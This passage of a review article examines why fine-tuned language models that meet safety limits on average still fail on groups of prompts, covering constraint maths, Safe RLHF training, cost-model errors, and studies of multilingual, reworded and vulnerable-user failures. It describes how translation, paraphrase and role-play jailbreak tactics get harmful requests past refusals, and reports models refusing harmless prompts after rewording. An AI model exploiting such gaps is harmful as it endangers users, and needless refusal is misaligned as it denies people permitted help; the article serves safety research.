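# Language models that are aligned on average but fail on groups of prompts: causes, guarantees and audits

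## What does it mean for a model to be aligned on average?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text, called the prompt, and produces another, called the response. Its developers want responses that are useful but stay within certain limits, such as not giving instructions for making weapons or encouraging self-harm. Alignment is the work of making a model behave as intended. A model is aligned on average if it stays within a limit when measured over all its prompts together. It can still break that limit repeatedly on one recognisable kind of prompt, such as requests in a particular language, if that kind is rare enough.

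Developers often summarize safety as an average. For example, Anthropic reported "high harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests" for its model Claude Opus 5, though it also tested some topics, such as election integrity, separately.

### Reward, cost and the limit on cost

Developers begin with a model trained on a very large collection of writing to predict text. They then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of data. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual three stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate example responses. In the second, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. (Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model,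 people prefer a response that scores 2 points higher about 88% of the time.) In the third, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model.

A single score has to cover both helpfulness and safety, which can conflict. For example, a thorough answer to "How to become a serial killer" is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), the source of this example, asked annotators to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. It used the harmlessness rankings, along with labels marking each response as safe or unsafe, to train a second scorer, the cost model, which should give harmful responses a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. Fine-tuning then tries to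 maximize the reward, or helpfulness score, while keeping cost within bounds that can be defined in several ways.

### Prompts, groups and rates

Let x be a prompt and y the model's response. The prompt distribution is how often the model receives each prompt. A response is a violation if a judge decides that it breaks the constraint. The judge may be a person but is usually another model. Let p(x) be the probability that the response to x is a violation. The overall violation rate r is the average of p(x) over the prompt distribution.

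A rate is therefore always relative to some distribution of prompts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the GPT-5 model of that time scored 91% compliance on more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI had picked these test cases because they were likely to produce bad responses, so we can't conclude that 9% of such conversations on ChatGPT went wrong.

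A group is a set of prompts that a stated rule can pick out. The rule is a function g, with g(x) = 1 if the prompt belongs and g(x) = 0 if it does not. The mass of the group, μ(g), is the share of all prompts that fall in it, and r(g) is the violation rate among those prompts alone. Groups may overlap. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, give the example of a question that needs high-school knowledge and is also about mathematics. (They define groups over pairs of prompt and response, which allows rules that look at the answer too.)

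Some very important groups make up a tiny share of prompts. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thinking or intent, 0.03% signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.01% possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups can overlap, since one message can show more than one kind of risk.

### Four forms of constraint

Let c(x) measure how badly the model does on a prompt x, such as the violation probability p(x) or the mean score from a cost model. The goal of keeping c(x) low has four common forms.

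| Form | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Average constraint | E[c(x)] ≤ ε | The mean cost over all prompts is within the limit ε. |
| Group constraint | E[c(x) given g(x) = 1] ≤ ε, for every g in a list G | The mean cost is within the limit inside each listed group. |
| Chance constraint | Pr(c(x) > τ) ≤ α | At most a share α of prompts cost more than the threshold τ. |
| Pointwise constraint | c(x) ≤ ε, for every x | No prompt goes over the limit, however rare it is. |

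The group constraint ranges from the average constraint to the pointwise constraint, depending on the list G. It is the average constraint when the only entry in G is "all prompts", and the pointwise constraint when G contains every possible set of prompts, because a single prompt over the limit is then a set that fails. Most practical questions are about lists between these two extremes.

Dai and colleagues first wrote a strict constraint, which required the cost to be at or below zero for every prompt and every response. They then replaced it with a constraint on the average cost, reasoning that reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee safety for all possible responses, and added an adjustable margin to make the average constraint stricter. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still defines Safe RLHF by the average constraint, but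 also lists later methods that replace it with stronger conditions.

### How much an average leaves open

Split all prompts into groups that do not overlap and together cover everything. The overall rate is then the sum of the groups' rates, each weighted by its mass:

r = μ(g₁)·r(g₁) + μ(g₂)·r(g₂) + … + μ(gₖ)·r(gₖ)

No term in the sum can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total. If the overall rate is at most ε, then μ(g)·r(g) ≤ ε for any group, which gives

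r(g) ≤ ε / μ(g)

The bound also holds for overlapping groups, because any one group and its complement form a valid split of the prompts. An overall limit alone does not imply a tighter bound for a group.

If the limit on the overall failure rate is 1% and a group holds 2% of prompts, the group's failure rate can be at most 0.01 / 0.02, or 50%. A model that fails on 40% of the group's prompts and 0.1% of all others has an overall failure rate of 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00898, about 0.9%, so it passes. The messages with signs of suicidal thinking make up only 0.05% of prompts, so the same calculation gives 2,000%, which places no restriction on the failure rate for that group. The model could fail on every one of these messages, and they would add only 0.05 percentage points to its overall failure rate, a twentieth of the limit.

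One response is to tighten the average limit, but holding a group g to a rate ρ this way requires ε to be as small as ρ·μ(g). Keeping that 0.05% group below 10% would need an overall rate under 0.005%, or one violation in 20,000 responses. Training to a stricter average limit also may not reduce violations in the groups that need it. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) repeatedly tightened the average limit for a small model that ranks search passages, and the largest violations stayed about as large as before. This result is at most suggestive for safety, since it comes from a ranking task.

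Another weakness of a limit on the average is that each group's share of traffic can change while the model does not. If the group that fails 40% of the time grows from 2% to 5% of traffic, the overall rate in the example rises to about 2.1%, more than double the limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure in three small models that answered multiple-choice questions and could decline when unsure. After the mix of groups shifted, a cut-off chosen to control the average error exceeded the error budget in up to 47% of trials. A group constraint avoids this problem as long as the rates within the groups don't change, because if the groups cover all prompts and each group's rate is within ε, the rate for any mixture of them is too.

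All of this arithmetic assumes that cost is never negative. That is true of a violation rate but not of a cost model's output, so a low average cost guarantees even less. Peng and colleagues give a case with two prompts, where one response has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5. The mean is −2.5, which is below a limit of zero, but half the responses are unsafe. They call this "safety compensation", meaning that very safe responses offset unsafe ones in the average. It also occurred in one of their experiments, which began from a model whose average cost already met the limit while nearly half of its responses were unsafe.

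A chance constraint limits the share of prompts whose cost exceeds a threshold, so very low costs on some prompts can't offset high costs on others. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) argue for chance constraints by proving how many prompts can exceed the threshold when only the mean cost is limited. If costs are never negative and their mean may be at most m, any share of prompts smaller than m/τ can still exceed the threshold τ. For example, with a mean limit of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.5, just under 10% of prompts can exceed the threshold.

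A chance constraint can also miss a failing group, because it limits how many prompts exceed the threshold regardless of which ones they are. In their main experiments, Entesari and Fazlyab allow a share α = 5% of the safety examples to exceed the threshold, so every prompt in a group smaller than that could exceed it. By the same reasoning as before, the share of a group's prompts over the threshold can be as large as α/μ(g). The model with the 40% group would pass a chance constraint with τ = 10% and α = 5%, even if every prompt in the group had a 40% chance of failure.

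### Why the group has to be identifiable

Every imperfect model has, by definition, a 100% violation rate on the set of prompts where it failed. This set is of little use because the rate is the same for every such model, and nobody can tell whether a new prompt belongs to the set until the model has answered it.

Some rules for identifying a group can be applied before the model answers, such as "the prompt is in Portuguese" or "the prompt asks about drug doses". In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), each user's observable context reveals which of several possibly overlapping groups the user belongs to. With a rule like this, a developer can collect fresh prompts from the group and measure r(g), warn users, or train further on the group. The developer can also send the group's prompts elsewhere, as OpenAI did when it moved sensitive conversations from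 other models to safer ones.

The rule need not be perfect, but its errors matter more when the group is small. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that a detector catches 99% of the messages in a group that makes up 0.05% of all messages, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Fewer than 5% of the flagged messages then belong to the group. If the model fails on 40% of the messages in the group and 0.1% of the others, it fails on about 2% of the flagged messages. The average over the flagged messages therefore hides the group's high failure rate, as the average over all messages did.

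### Failure across prompts and failure by chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. An overall failure rate of 1% could therefore come from a model that fails with probability p(x) = 1% on every prompt x, or from one that always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. A test with one response per prompt gives both models the same expected score, but only the second can do worse on some groups of prompts than on others.

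Repeated sampling separates them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance of a test result into the variance across questions and the average variance over repeated answers to one question. For violations, which either happen or do not, this reads

r(1 − r) = Var[p(x)] + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]

The left side is the same for both models, but it comes entirely from chance within a prompt (the second term) in the first model and entirely from differences between prompts in the second model.

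In real models, chance failure within a prompt and a bad group of prompts can occur together. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, with different random seeds and different settings for randomness. Depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) changed at least once for between 18% and 28% of the requests. Some of the changes were errors by the judge that assigned the verdicts, so the true figures are probably a little lower. Instability also varied by topic. When Larsen sorted requests by keyword, 89% of the 112 about copyright were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 verdicts agreed, while none of the 15 about self-harm were.

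The distinction also affects what a pointwise constraint can require. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated p(x), the probability that a given prompt draws out a harmful response, and found many prompts where it was below 1% but not zero. A thousand prompts at 0.1% each have a 63% chance of producing at least one violation. Dai and colleagues started from the requirement that every possible response be safe, which means p(x) = 0 for every prompt. Hounie and colleagues use a weaker constraint in their safety experiments, requiring that the probability of a refusal be high enough on each unsafe prompt.

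### Calibration

If p(x) were known for every prompt, finding bad groups would be a matter of bookkeeping. In practice developers have to estimate it, typically with a risk score: a number s between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a response is a violation. The basic test of such a score is calibration, which requires that

Pr(violation given s = v) = v, for every value v that the score takes

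So if 1,000 responses get a score of 0.1, about 100 of them should turn out to be violations.

Calibration is weaker than it sounds because it is also a property of averages. If every response from the model with the 40% group had a score of 0.009, the scores would be almost exactly calibrated but would not help locate the failures. Detommaso and colleagues give the example of questions about US state capitals and requests for academic citations, on which a model's accuracy is likely to differ widely. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a violation, and the 1,000 responses with a score of 0.1 consist of 800 about capitals, 20 of them wrong, and 200 citations, 80 of them wrong. The score is calibrated because 100 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, but the true rate is 2.5% for capitals and 40% for citations. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a list, so this score would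 fail if either kind of question were on the list.

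## How does fine-tuning produce models that pass on average and fail on some prompts?

A limit on the average allows failures on some prompts, but it doesn't explain why training would produce them or why they would cluster on particular prompts. The causes lie partly in how constrained training adds up costs, and partly in the training data and the model that scores the responses. Researchers have tested some of these causes in controlled experiments, but the evidence for others is mostly correlational.

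### Safety compensation and the single multiplier

Safe RLHF dates from 2023, but later methods still build on it. Let R(x, y) be the reward and C(x, y) the cost of response y to prompt x, and let d be the adjustable margin. The training problem is

maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Dai and colleagues solve it with the Lagrangian method, which turns a constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, the multiplier:

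minimize over models, and maximize over λ ≥ 0, the quantity −E[R(x, y)] + λ·(E[C(x, y)] + d)

Training alternates between two steps. It adjusts the model to raise R − λC on a batch of prompts, and then it adjusts the multiplier by the rule

ln λ(new) = ln λ + η·λ·(E[C] + d)

Here η is a step size, and a running average of recent costs estimates E[C]. The multiplier rises when this average is above the limit and falls when it is below.

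Because λ is the same for every prompt, lowering the cost by one point improves the training objective equally whether the cost goes from 5 to 4 or from −10 to −11, although only the first change brings an unsafe response closer to being safe. Training can therefore meet the average constraint by lowering the cost on the prompts where that is easiest. Hounie and colleagues note that an average constraint has one multiplier for the whole dataset, while a pointwise constraint has one for each training example.

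The pressure to reduce cost also fades while some prompts still fail. In the safety compensation example by Peng and colleagues, two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, so the mean is −2.5. The first training round of Safe RLHF started with λ at 1, η at 0.01 and d at 0. A mean of −2.5 would then lower λ by about 2.5% in one update, even though one of the two responses is unsafe. If the mean stayed there, λ would halve in about 40 updates. Safe RLHF weights the reward by 1/(1 + λ) and the cost by λ/(1 + λ), so the cost's weight would drop from a half to a third.

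This fading is deliberate, because Dai and colleagues wanted to avoid a model that sacrifices helpfulness to become safer than it needs to be. Adding a margin, d, makes the limit stricter but doesn't change the weighting. In the second and third rounds they set d to 3, which requires a mean cost of −3 or lower. The pair −10 and 5 would then fail, but −12 and 5 would pass.

Peng and colleagues tested whether this happens in real training. They trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, on three sets of prompts, five times each. Its average cost began above the limit on one set, close to it on another and below it on the third. On the third set (the case with nearly half of the responses unsafe), training under the average constraint made the model no safer. In the runs they report in an appendix, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe at the end. A variant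 that ignored negative costs and never lowered the multiplier left only a few unsafe. Because the variant changed both things at once, the comparison doesn't show whether offsetting costs or the falling multiplier matters more, but it is good evidence that the two together cause failures.

The same group trained a second model, Llama3.2-3B, with Safe RLHF. Its average cost fell to −6.92, well below the limit of zero, but the cost model still rated 23% of its responses unsafe.

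An average constraint is still useful. Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, in which Dai and colleagues also added new prompts, the share of responses that human annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Later methods also constrain the average. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same update rule to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the trained model will probably meet the constraint, but the constraint is still on the expected cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average is over the limit. Once the average meets the limit, the penalty stops completely rather than fading, even for prompts that still fail.

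### A small mean can hide large regressions

Compensation in this sense needs negative costs, but an average can hide serious failures even when no cost is negative. Entesari and Fazlyab study the fine-tuning of a safe model for a new task. For each safety prompt, they measure degradation as the drop in the log-probability of the desired safe response. A degradation of 2 makes this response e², or about 7.4, times less likely, so a refusal that had a probability of 90% would fall to 12%.

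They show by construction that even if the mean of a non-negative degradation Z is at most m, Z can exceed a threshold τ > m with any probability α < m/τ. Since ατ < m, there is a small δ > 0 for which α(τ + δ) ≤ m. Let Z equal τ + δ with probability α and 0 otherwise. Then Z exceeds τ with probability α, and its mean, α(τ + δ), is at most m.

Suppose 5% of prompts degrade by 2 and the rest do not change. The mean degradation is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. The mean is also 0.1 if every prompt degrades by 0.1, which makes each safe response about 10% less likely, or if 1% of prompts degrade by 10 and the rest do not change, which makes the safe responses to those prompts about 22,000 times less likely. All three models meet a limit of 0.1 on the mean.

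Limiting the average does limit how many prompts can degrade badly. By Markov's inequality, the share of prompts with a degradation of τ or more is at most m/τ. With m = 0.1, no more than 5% of prompts can degrade by 2 or more. But this bound requires Z to be non-negative, and the average constraint that Entesari and Fazlyab criticize counts improvements as negative degradation. Under that constraint, 10% of prompts can degrade by 2, twice the 5% maximum, if the others improve by 0.12, because the mean is then 0.092, still below 0.1.

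The proposition shows only that a limit on the mean allows a model to do badly on 5% of prompts. Whether training tends to produce such a model, and whether those prompts have anything in common, depend on which prompts training affects and how strongly.

### Rare prompts contribute little to each update

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters along the gradient, the direction that improves the training objective fastest. For an average objective and groups that do not overlap, the gradient is a weighted sum of the groups' own gradients:

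G = μ(g₁)·G(g₁) + μ(g₂)·G(g₂) + … + μ(gₖ)·G(gₖ)

If a group makes up 0.05% of the prompts and the gradients of all other prompts point in the opposite direction, the group's own gradient must be about 2,000 times as large as theirs to cancel them out. If batches contain 128 randomly chosen prompts, about 94% of them would include no prompt from the group.

Giving each group an equal share of the data does not give it an equal influence on training, because each term depends on the size of G(g) as well as on mass, and that size varies a great deal. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained three small models on mixtures of tasks and drew every task equally often. In one mixture, squared gradients for simple arithmetic were still up to 33 times as large as those for harder mathematics. In another, squared gradients for programming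 were up to 15 times as large as those for mathematics. The large gradients didn't mean that the model was learning more from those tasks, since programming was among the tasks that improved least. Drawing tasks in proportion to their gradients brought no consistent benefit, and for the largest model it lowered the average score on both mixtures.

Wu and colleagues' method, like much recent reinforcement learning, scores each response relative to other responses to the same prompt. If every response succeeds or every response fails, the scores don't differ and the expected gradient is close to zero. A model that always complies with one kind of harmful request could therefore get almost no correction, however often such requests appear in training. This is an extrapolation, since Wu and colleagues studied mathematics, programming and finance questions and did not test safety.

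Hounie and colleagues note that whether a model meets a constraint on a given input depends both on how hard the input is and on how well the training data represent it. Rare prompts are often hard too, so observing that models do worse on them doesn't show that their rarity is the cause.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned classifiers on datasets of a fixed size and varied one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The tasks included detecting toxic online comments, reading chest X-rays and finding skin lesions. Some groups were unaffected. The X-ray model, for example, did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. But the skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none of them.

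The best predictor of which groups would suffer was how separately the model already represented the groups internally. A group's rarity in the earlier training data and the model's initial accuracy on it were not reliable predictors. The researchers prove a special case. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the last layer and, for each correct label, the model's internal representations of two groups are nearly the same. Then changing the mix of groups cannot much alter the accuracy on either one. Beyond that case, their evidence is a correlation and some preliminary experiments that manipulate the separation directly.

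This was a study of classifiers, so applying it to chat models is partly guesswork. If the result carries over, scarcity should hurt most where a model handles a group of prompts differently from the rest, perhaps because they are in a language that was rare in its training data. It should hurt much less where the group differs only in details that the model ignores.

### Errors in the cost model

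Training can respond only to the violations that the cost model detects. If a model fails on 40% of the prompts in a group and the cost model detects a quarter of those failures, the measured violation rate is 10%. The other failures are counted as acceptable, and training reinforces them if the reward model scores them as helpful. A separate constraint for the group would not fix this, because the same cost model would still measure the violations.

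Pandit and colleagues found signs that such errors depend on the wording of a response. They gave the Safe RLHF cost model a question about how a character in a book could pick a lock, along with a reply that this is impossible without a lockpick and that one should call a locksmith. The cost model scored the reply as unsafe. It also scored a refusal to help obtain government data as unsafe, and that refusal included the words "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues also warn that a harmful reply can pass because it avoids the trigger words. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur in any group.

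Pandit and colleagues trace part of the problem to learning from comparisons. When annotators compare two harmless responses, they must still mark one as more harmful, and the cost model learns to score it higher. With k responses there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so they argue that the comparisons outweigh the labels. In their toy example, five responses are enough to push a harmless one into the unsafe range. The argument is weaker against the formula that Dai and colleagues published, because it includes both responses' safety labels with every comparison, so label terms outnumber comparisons two to one.

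Comparisons determine only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 points to every response to one prompt would leave all of its comparisons unchanged. The safety labels in Safe RLHF help determine whether a response's score should be above or below zero, but they do not establish that −10 on one prompt is twice as far from the boundary as 5 on another. An average treats the two scores as if they were in the same unit. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) puts rewards on a common scale by replacing each response's reward with the share of a reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. Doing this with a safety cost would be risky, because the best of several unsafe responses would still rank first.

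Some evidence suggests that the cost model's accuracy depends on the mix of prompts. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 95.62% of test responses as safe or unsafe. In the second round, after researchers had attacked the language model by hand and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses, it classified 84.54% correctly. But the cost model and its test data changed along with the prompts, so the new prompts may not have caused the drop. Pandit and colleagues got better results than Safe RLHF, but they replaced both the cost model and the penalty, so the cost model's contribution is unclear. A cleaner experiment would add errors to the cost model for one group of prompts, change nothing else, and measure that group's violation rate after training.

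### Gaps in the safety data

An average constraint is computed over the training prompts. A group of prompts that is missing from training contributes nothing to the average, so even a very strict constraint doesn't limit how the model behaves on that group. Its behavior there depends on how well its safety training generalizes.

Language is the clearest example of how missing data might cause failures. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes open safety datasets as heavily centred on English. One reason is that language models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, and translation is the cheapest way to produce data in other languages. In one test, the open model Olmo-3.1-32B gave unsafe answers to none of the English prompts and to 13.7% of the translated ones. That fits the idea that missing data cause failures, but Llama-3.3-70B showed the reverse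 pattern, with 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation. The models differ in much more than their safety data, so neither comparison isolates the cause. Neuwinger and colleagues also trained models on wider multilingual data and report better safety outside English, which is more direct evidence.

*HyperSafe* (2026) describes a method for restoring the safety of models that fine-tuning has damaged, and includes an experiment that removes one category of training data at a time. The harmful response rate was 0.05% with all 18 kinds of data and 4.88% without the instruction-following data. Removing mathematics and code raised the rate only to 0.08%, and removing dialogue had no effect. Which kinds of prompt the data cover therefore matters more than how many kinds they cover. However, the rate rose on every task held out for testing, so the damage was not confined to prompts like the missing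 ones.

*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence of damage concentrated in one group. The researchers wrote 1,000 harmless training examples in English with the help of a language model, translated them into eight other languages and fine-tuned six small models on each version. They then sent the models 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language of fine-tuning. After training on the Portuguese version, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. The same model generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English after training in another language, so testing only in English could have shown an improvement.

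The examples had the same content in every language, so the difference must have come from the language itself, apart from any flaws in translation. The direction of the effect depended on the model. Llama-3.2-3B became more compliant in English after every version of the training, but in the language of fine-tuning after only about half of them. The smallest Qwen model mostly became less compliant, possibly because training had damaged it overall. None of the versions contained safety data, so the experiment does not measure the effect of adding some in Portuguese.

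Wider coverage does not always help. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) trained detectors of harmful prompts on ten languages instead of English alone, with 6,000 examples per language. The average score fell by 0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector for one family of models improved by 0.033, and those for the other three got worse. A model's own responses might benefit more than detectors did, but this result is a reason not to assume that every gap between languages comes from missing data.

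### Counting violations as 0 or 1

If training scores each violation as 1 and every other response as 0, very safe responses can no longer offset unsafe ones. The two costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 1, and their mean of 0.5 exceeds any sensible limit. Some compensation is still possible, because groups with violation rates below the limit ε allow another group's rate to exceed it, up to ε/μ(g). The single multiplier also still falls once the overall violation rate is below ε, regardless of which prompts fail.

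If each response is scored 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the mean score is the share of responses that are violations, so limiting the mean also limits how often violations occur. But a limit on the mean of p(x), the probability of a violation on prompt x, still allows p(x) to be high on some prompts.

Replacing the cost model's graded scores with 0 or 1 removes differences in their scale, but it doesn't give rare prompts more weight, catch violations that the cost model misses, or fill gaps in the safety data. It can also make the vanishing gradient worse. If all the responses to a prompt score 1, training that compares them gets no signal from that prompt, whereas graded scores could still distinguish a bad response from a slightly less bad one.

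It is also unclear how much useful information a cost of exactly 0 or 1 omits. When Dai and colleagues used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with their cost model, which was also trained on rankings. Pandit and colleagues trained their cost model only on safe and unsafe labels and report about 92% agreement with human safety judgments. Both classifiers produce graded scores, so neither result tests a 0-or-1 cost.

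## On which kinds of prompts do aligned models fail?

To find groups of prompts on which models fail, researchers sort test prompts by language, wording, topic, task, who is asking, or similarity to the fine-tuning data. Most of these prompts are meant to provoke failures, so a group's failure rate is useful mainly when compared with the rate on the rest of the same test. Most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of which kinds of prompts models can fail on than of how often the newest models fail on them.

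### Language

Most safety training and testing is in English, so other languages are an obvious place to look for failures. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark of matching harmful prompts in English and four West African languages, reports one of the largest gaps in refusal rates, with about 90% of prompts refused in English and between 35% and 55% in the other languages.

A model can fail to refuse a prompt without giving a harmful answer. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compared refusals in English and Somali for four open-weight models. Three of them answered most of the Somali prompts with text that was incoherent, off-topic or in an unrelated language.

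*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) separates the two problems by also sending harmless requests. The models refused harmful requests less often in languages with less training text, but they still answered the harmless ones, so they had not simply lost the ability to follow instructions. Their activations also still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B went back to refusing when the researchers added the activation pattern that marks harmfulness in widely used languages, so it had apparently detected the harm without acting on it.

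Some models refuse harmful prompts at nearly the same rate across languages. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tested models on harmful prompts with different parts translated. GPT-5.4-mini refused 97.4% to 99.5% of the prompts in each of the nine language combinations, while a Mistral model's refusal rate varied more.

In other models the gap is reversed. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,235 harmful tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive military information. The prompts used jailbreak tactics, such as role-play, meant to get around safety training. Three judge models answered yes-or-no questions about what each response revealed, and the paper combined the answers into a risk score from 0 to 100, with more weight on more dangerous content. On the 565 tasks not tied to a particular country, translating the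 prompt into Korean lowered the risk score by 10 points on average, and 12 of the 14 models scored lower in Korean.

The prompts, rather than the models, probably explain part of that drop. The testers had refined their tactics against mostly American models, and translation may have made those tactics less effective. The researchers therefore reduced every task to a plain request of one or two sentences. Models complied with 9.6% of these requests, and the average difference between the languages shrank to 0.9 percentage points.

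This small average combines large differences in opposite directions. The five closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, complied with requests 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while the five general-purpose open-weight models complied 6.0 points more often. Of the four models from Korean developers, two complied less often in Korean (HyperCLOVA X by 15.0 points) and two showed almost no difference. Neuwinger and colleagues found a similar split between models in their translation tests. The same language can therefore be a failing group for one model and unusually safe for another, so one model's results don't reliably predict another's.

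### Wording

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) varied only how harmful requests were expressed. They took 370 requests from two public test sets and prepared four new versions of each: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They gave the same texts to five models, with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. A Claude model judged the responses. None of the tested models came from its developer, and its judgments agreed closely with a human annotator's on a sample of 185 responses.

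The table gives the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer. The second column is the mean rate across the five wordings. The last column gives the share of a separate set of 250 harmless prompts that the model answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other.

| Model | Original wording | Mean of five wordings | Unsafe in at least one wording | Harmless prompts newly refused |
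|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 25.1% | 18.0% |

No way of rewording the prompts reliably raised the unsafe rate. In 20 comparisons with the original wording, Zhou and colleagues found only six statistically significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. Five were decreases, and the sixth was an increase from 7.6% to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese.

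For three of the five models, the average violation rate over all wordings is lower than the rate for the original wording, so testing only the original would not have understated their average. But it would have missed requests that get through only when reworded. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly twice as many requests get through in at least one wording as in the original. That figure can only rise as testers add wordings, so it is closer to what a persistent user could achieve by rephrasing than to a violation rate for ordinary traffic.

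To check whether these changes were noise, the researchers sent the original wording five times to two of the models. DeepSeek-V3's text differed in 98% of the repeats, but neither model gave an unsafe answer to any request it had handled safely the first time. Random generation and inconsistent judging therefore explain almost none of the effect at temperature zero. At ordinary settings, chance would add to the effect, as it did when Larsen repeated requests.

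The experiment covered only English and Chinese, and three of the four rewrites depended on the same machine translation system. Some rewrites also softened the request. The judge considered the harmful intent intact in 82.4% of the indirect versions, compared with 92% to 94% of the others, so indirect questions appear safer partly because of this softening.

It is hard to write a rule g(x) that groups these failures, because the prompts that fail share no obvious property. One request causes a violation when paraphrased, another only when translated. A rule that selects all paraphrased prompts is easy to write, but that group has an ordinary violation rate. Testing each request in more wordings finds more of the failures. Of the requests that fail in at least one of the five wordings, one wording reveals 53% on average, and three reveal 85%.

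### The user's circumstances

The same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 48 questions about health and personal finance. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, taking into account factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A judge model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the person in a profile.

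For a generic user, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", on both health and financial questions and for all three models. For users of medium vulnerability, scores were about a point lower than for a generic user on health questions and no lower on financial ones. For the least vulnerable users, scores were at least as high as for a generic user.

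The models here could not know who was asking, so they did not treat vulnerable people worse, but the same answers were more harmful to those people. Neither a rule based only on the prompt's text nor a test without information about users can identify this group.

In practice people often mention their circumstances, so the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating the judge gave without the profile. The facts that professionals considered most relevant were nearly the same as those that users said they would be most likely to mention, so choosing from one list or the other made no clear difference.

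The size of the gap is uncertain because nobody checked the judge's ratings against those of experts. A judge given details of someone's debts and illnesses might rate almost any advice lower. Still, the drop for highly vulnerable users appeared in all six combinations of model and field. It is also plausible because some advice, such as taking up hard exercise, is riskier for someone with a heart condition.

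### Risks that a good average conceals

The clearest examples of models that do well on average but fail on some groups of prompts come from a benchmark of how safely models respond to Chinese adolescents. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 715 single messages and 100 four-turn conversations. A language model drafted the scenarios and the researchers reviewed them. A judge scored responses from −2 to +2, with negative scores for responses that encouraged something risky or made it easier.

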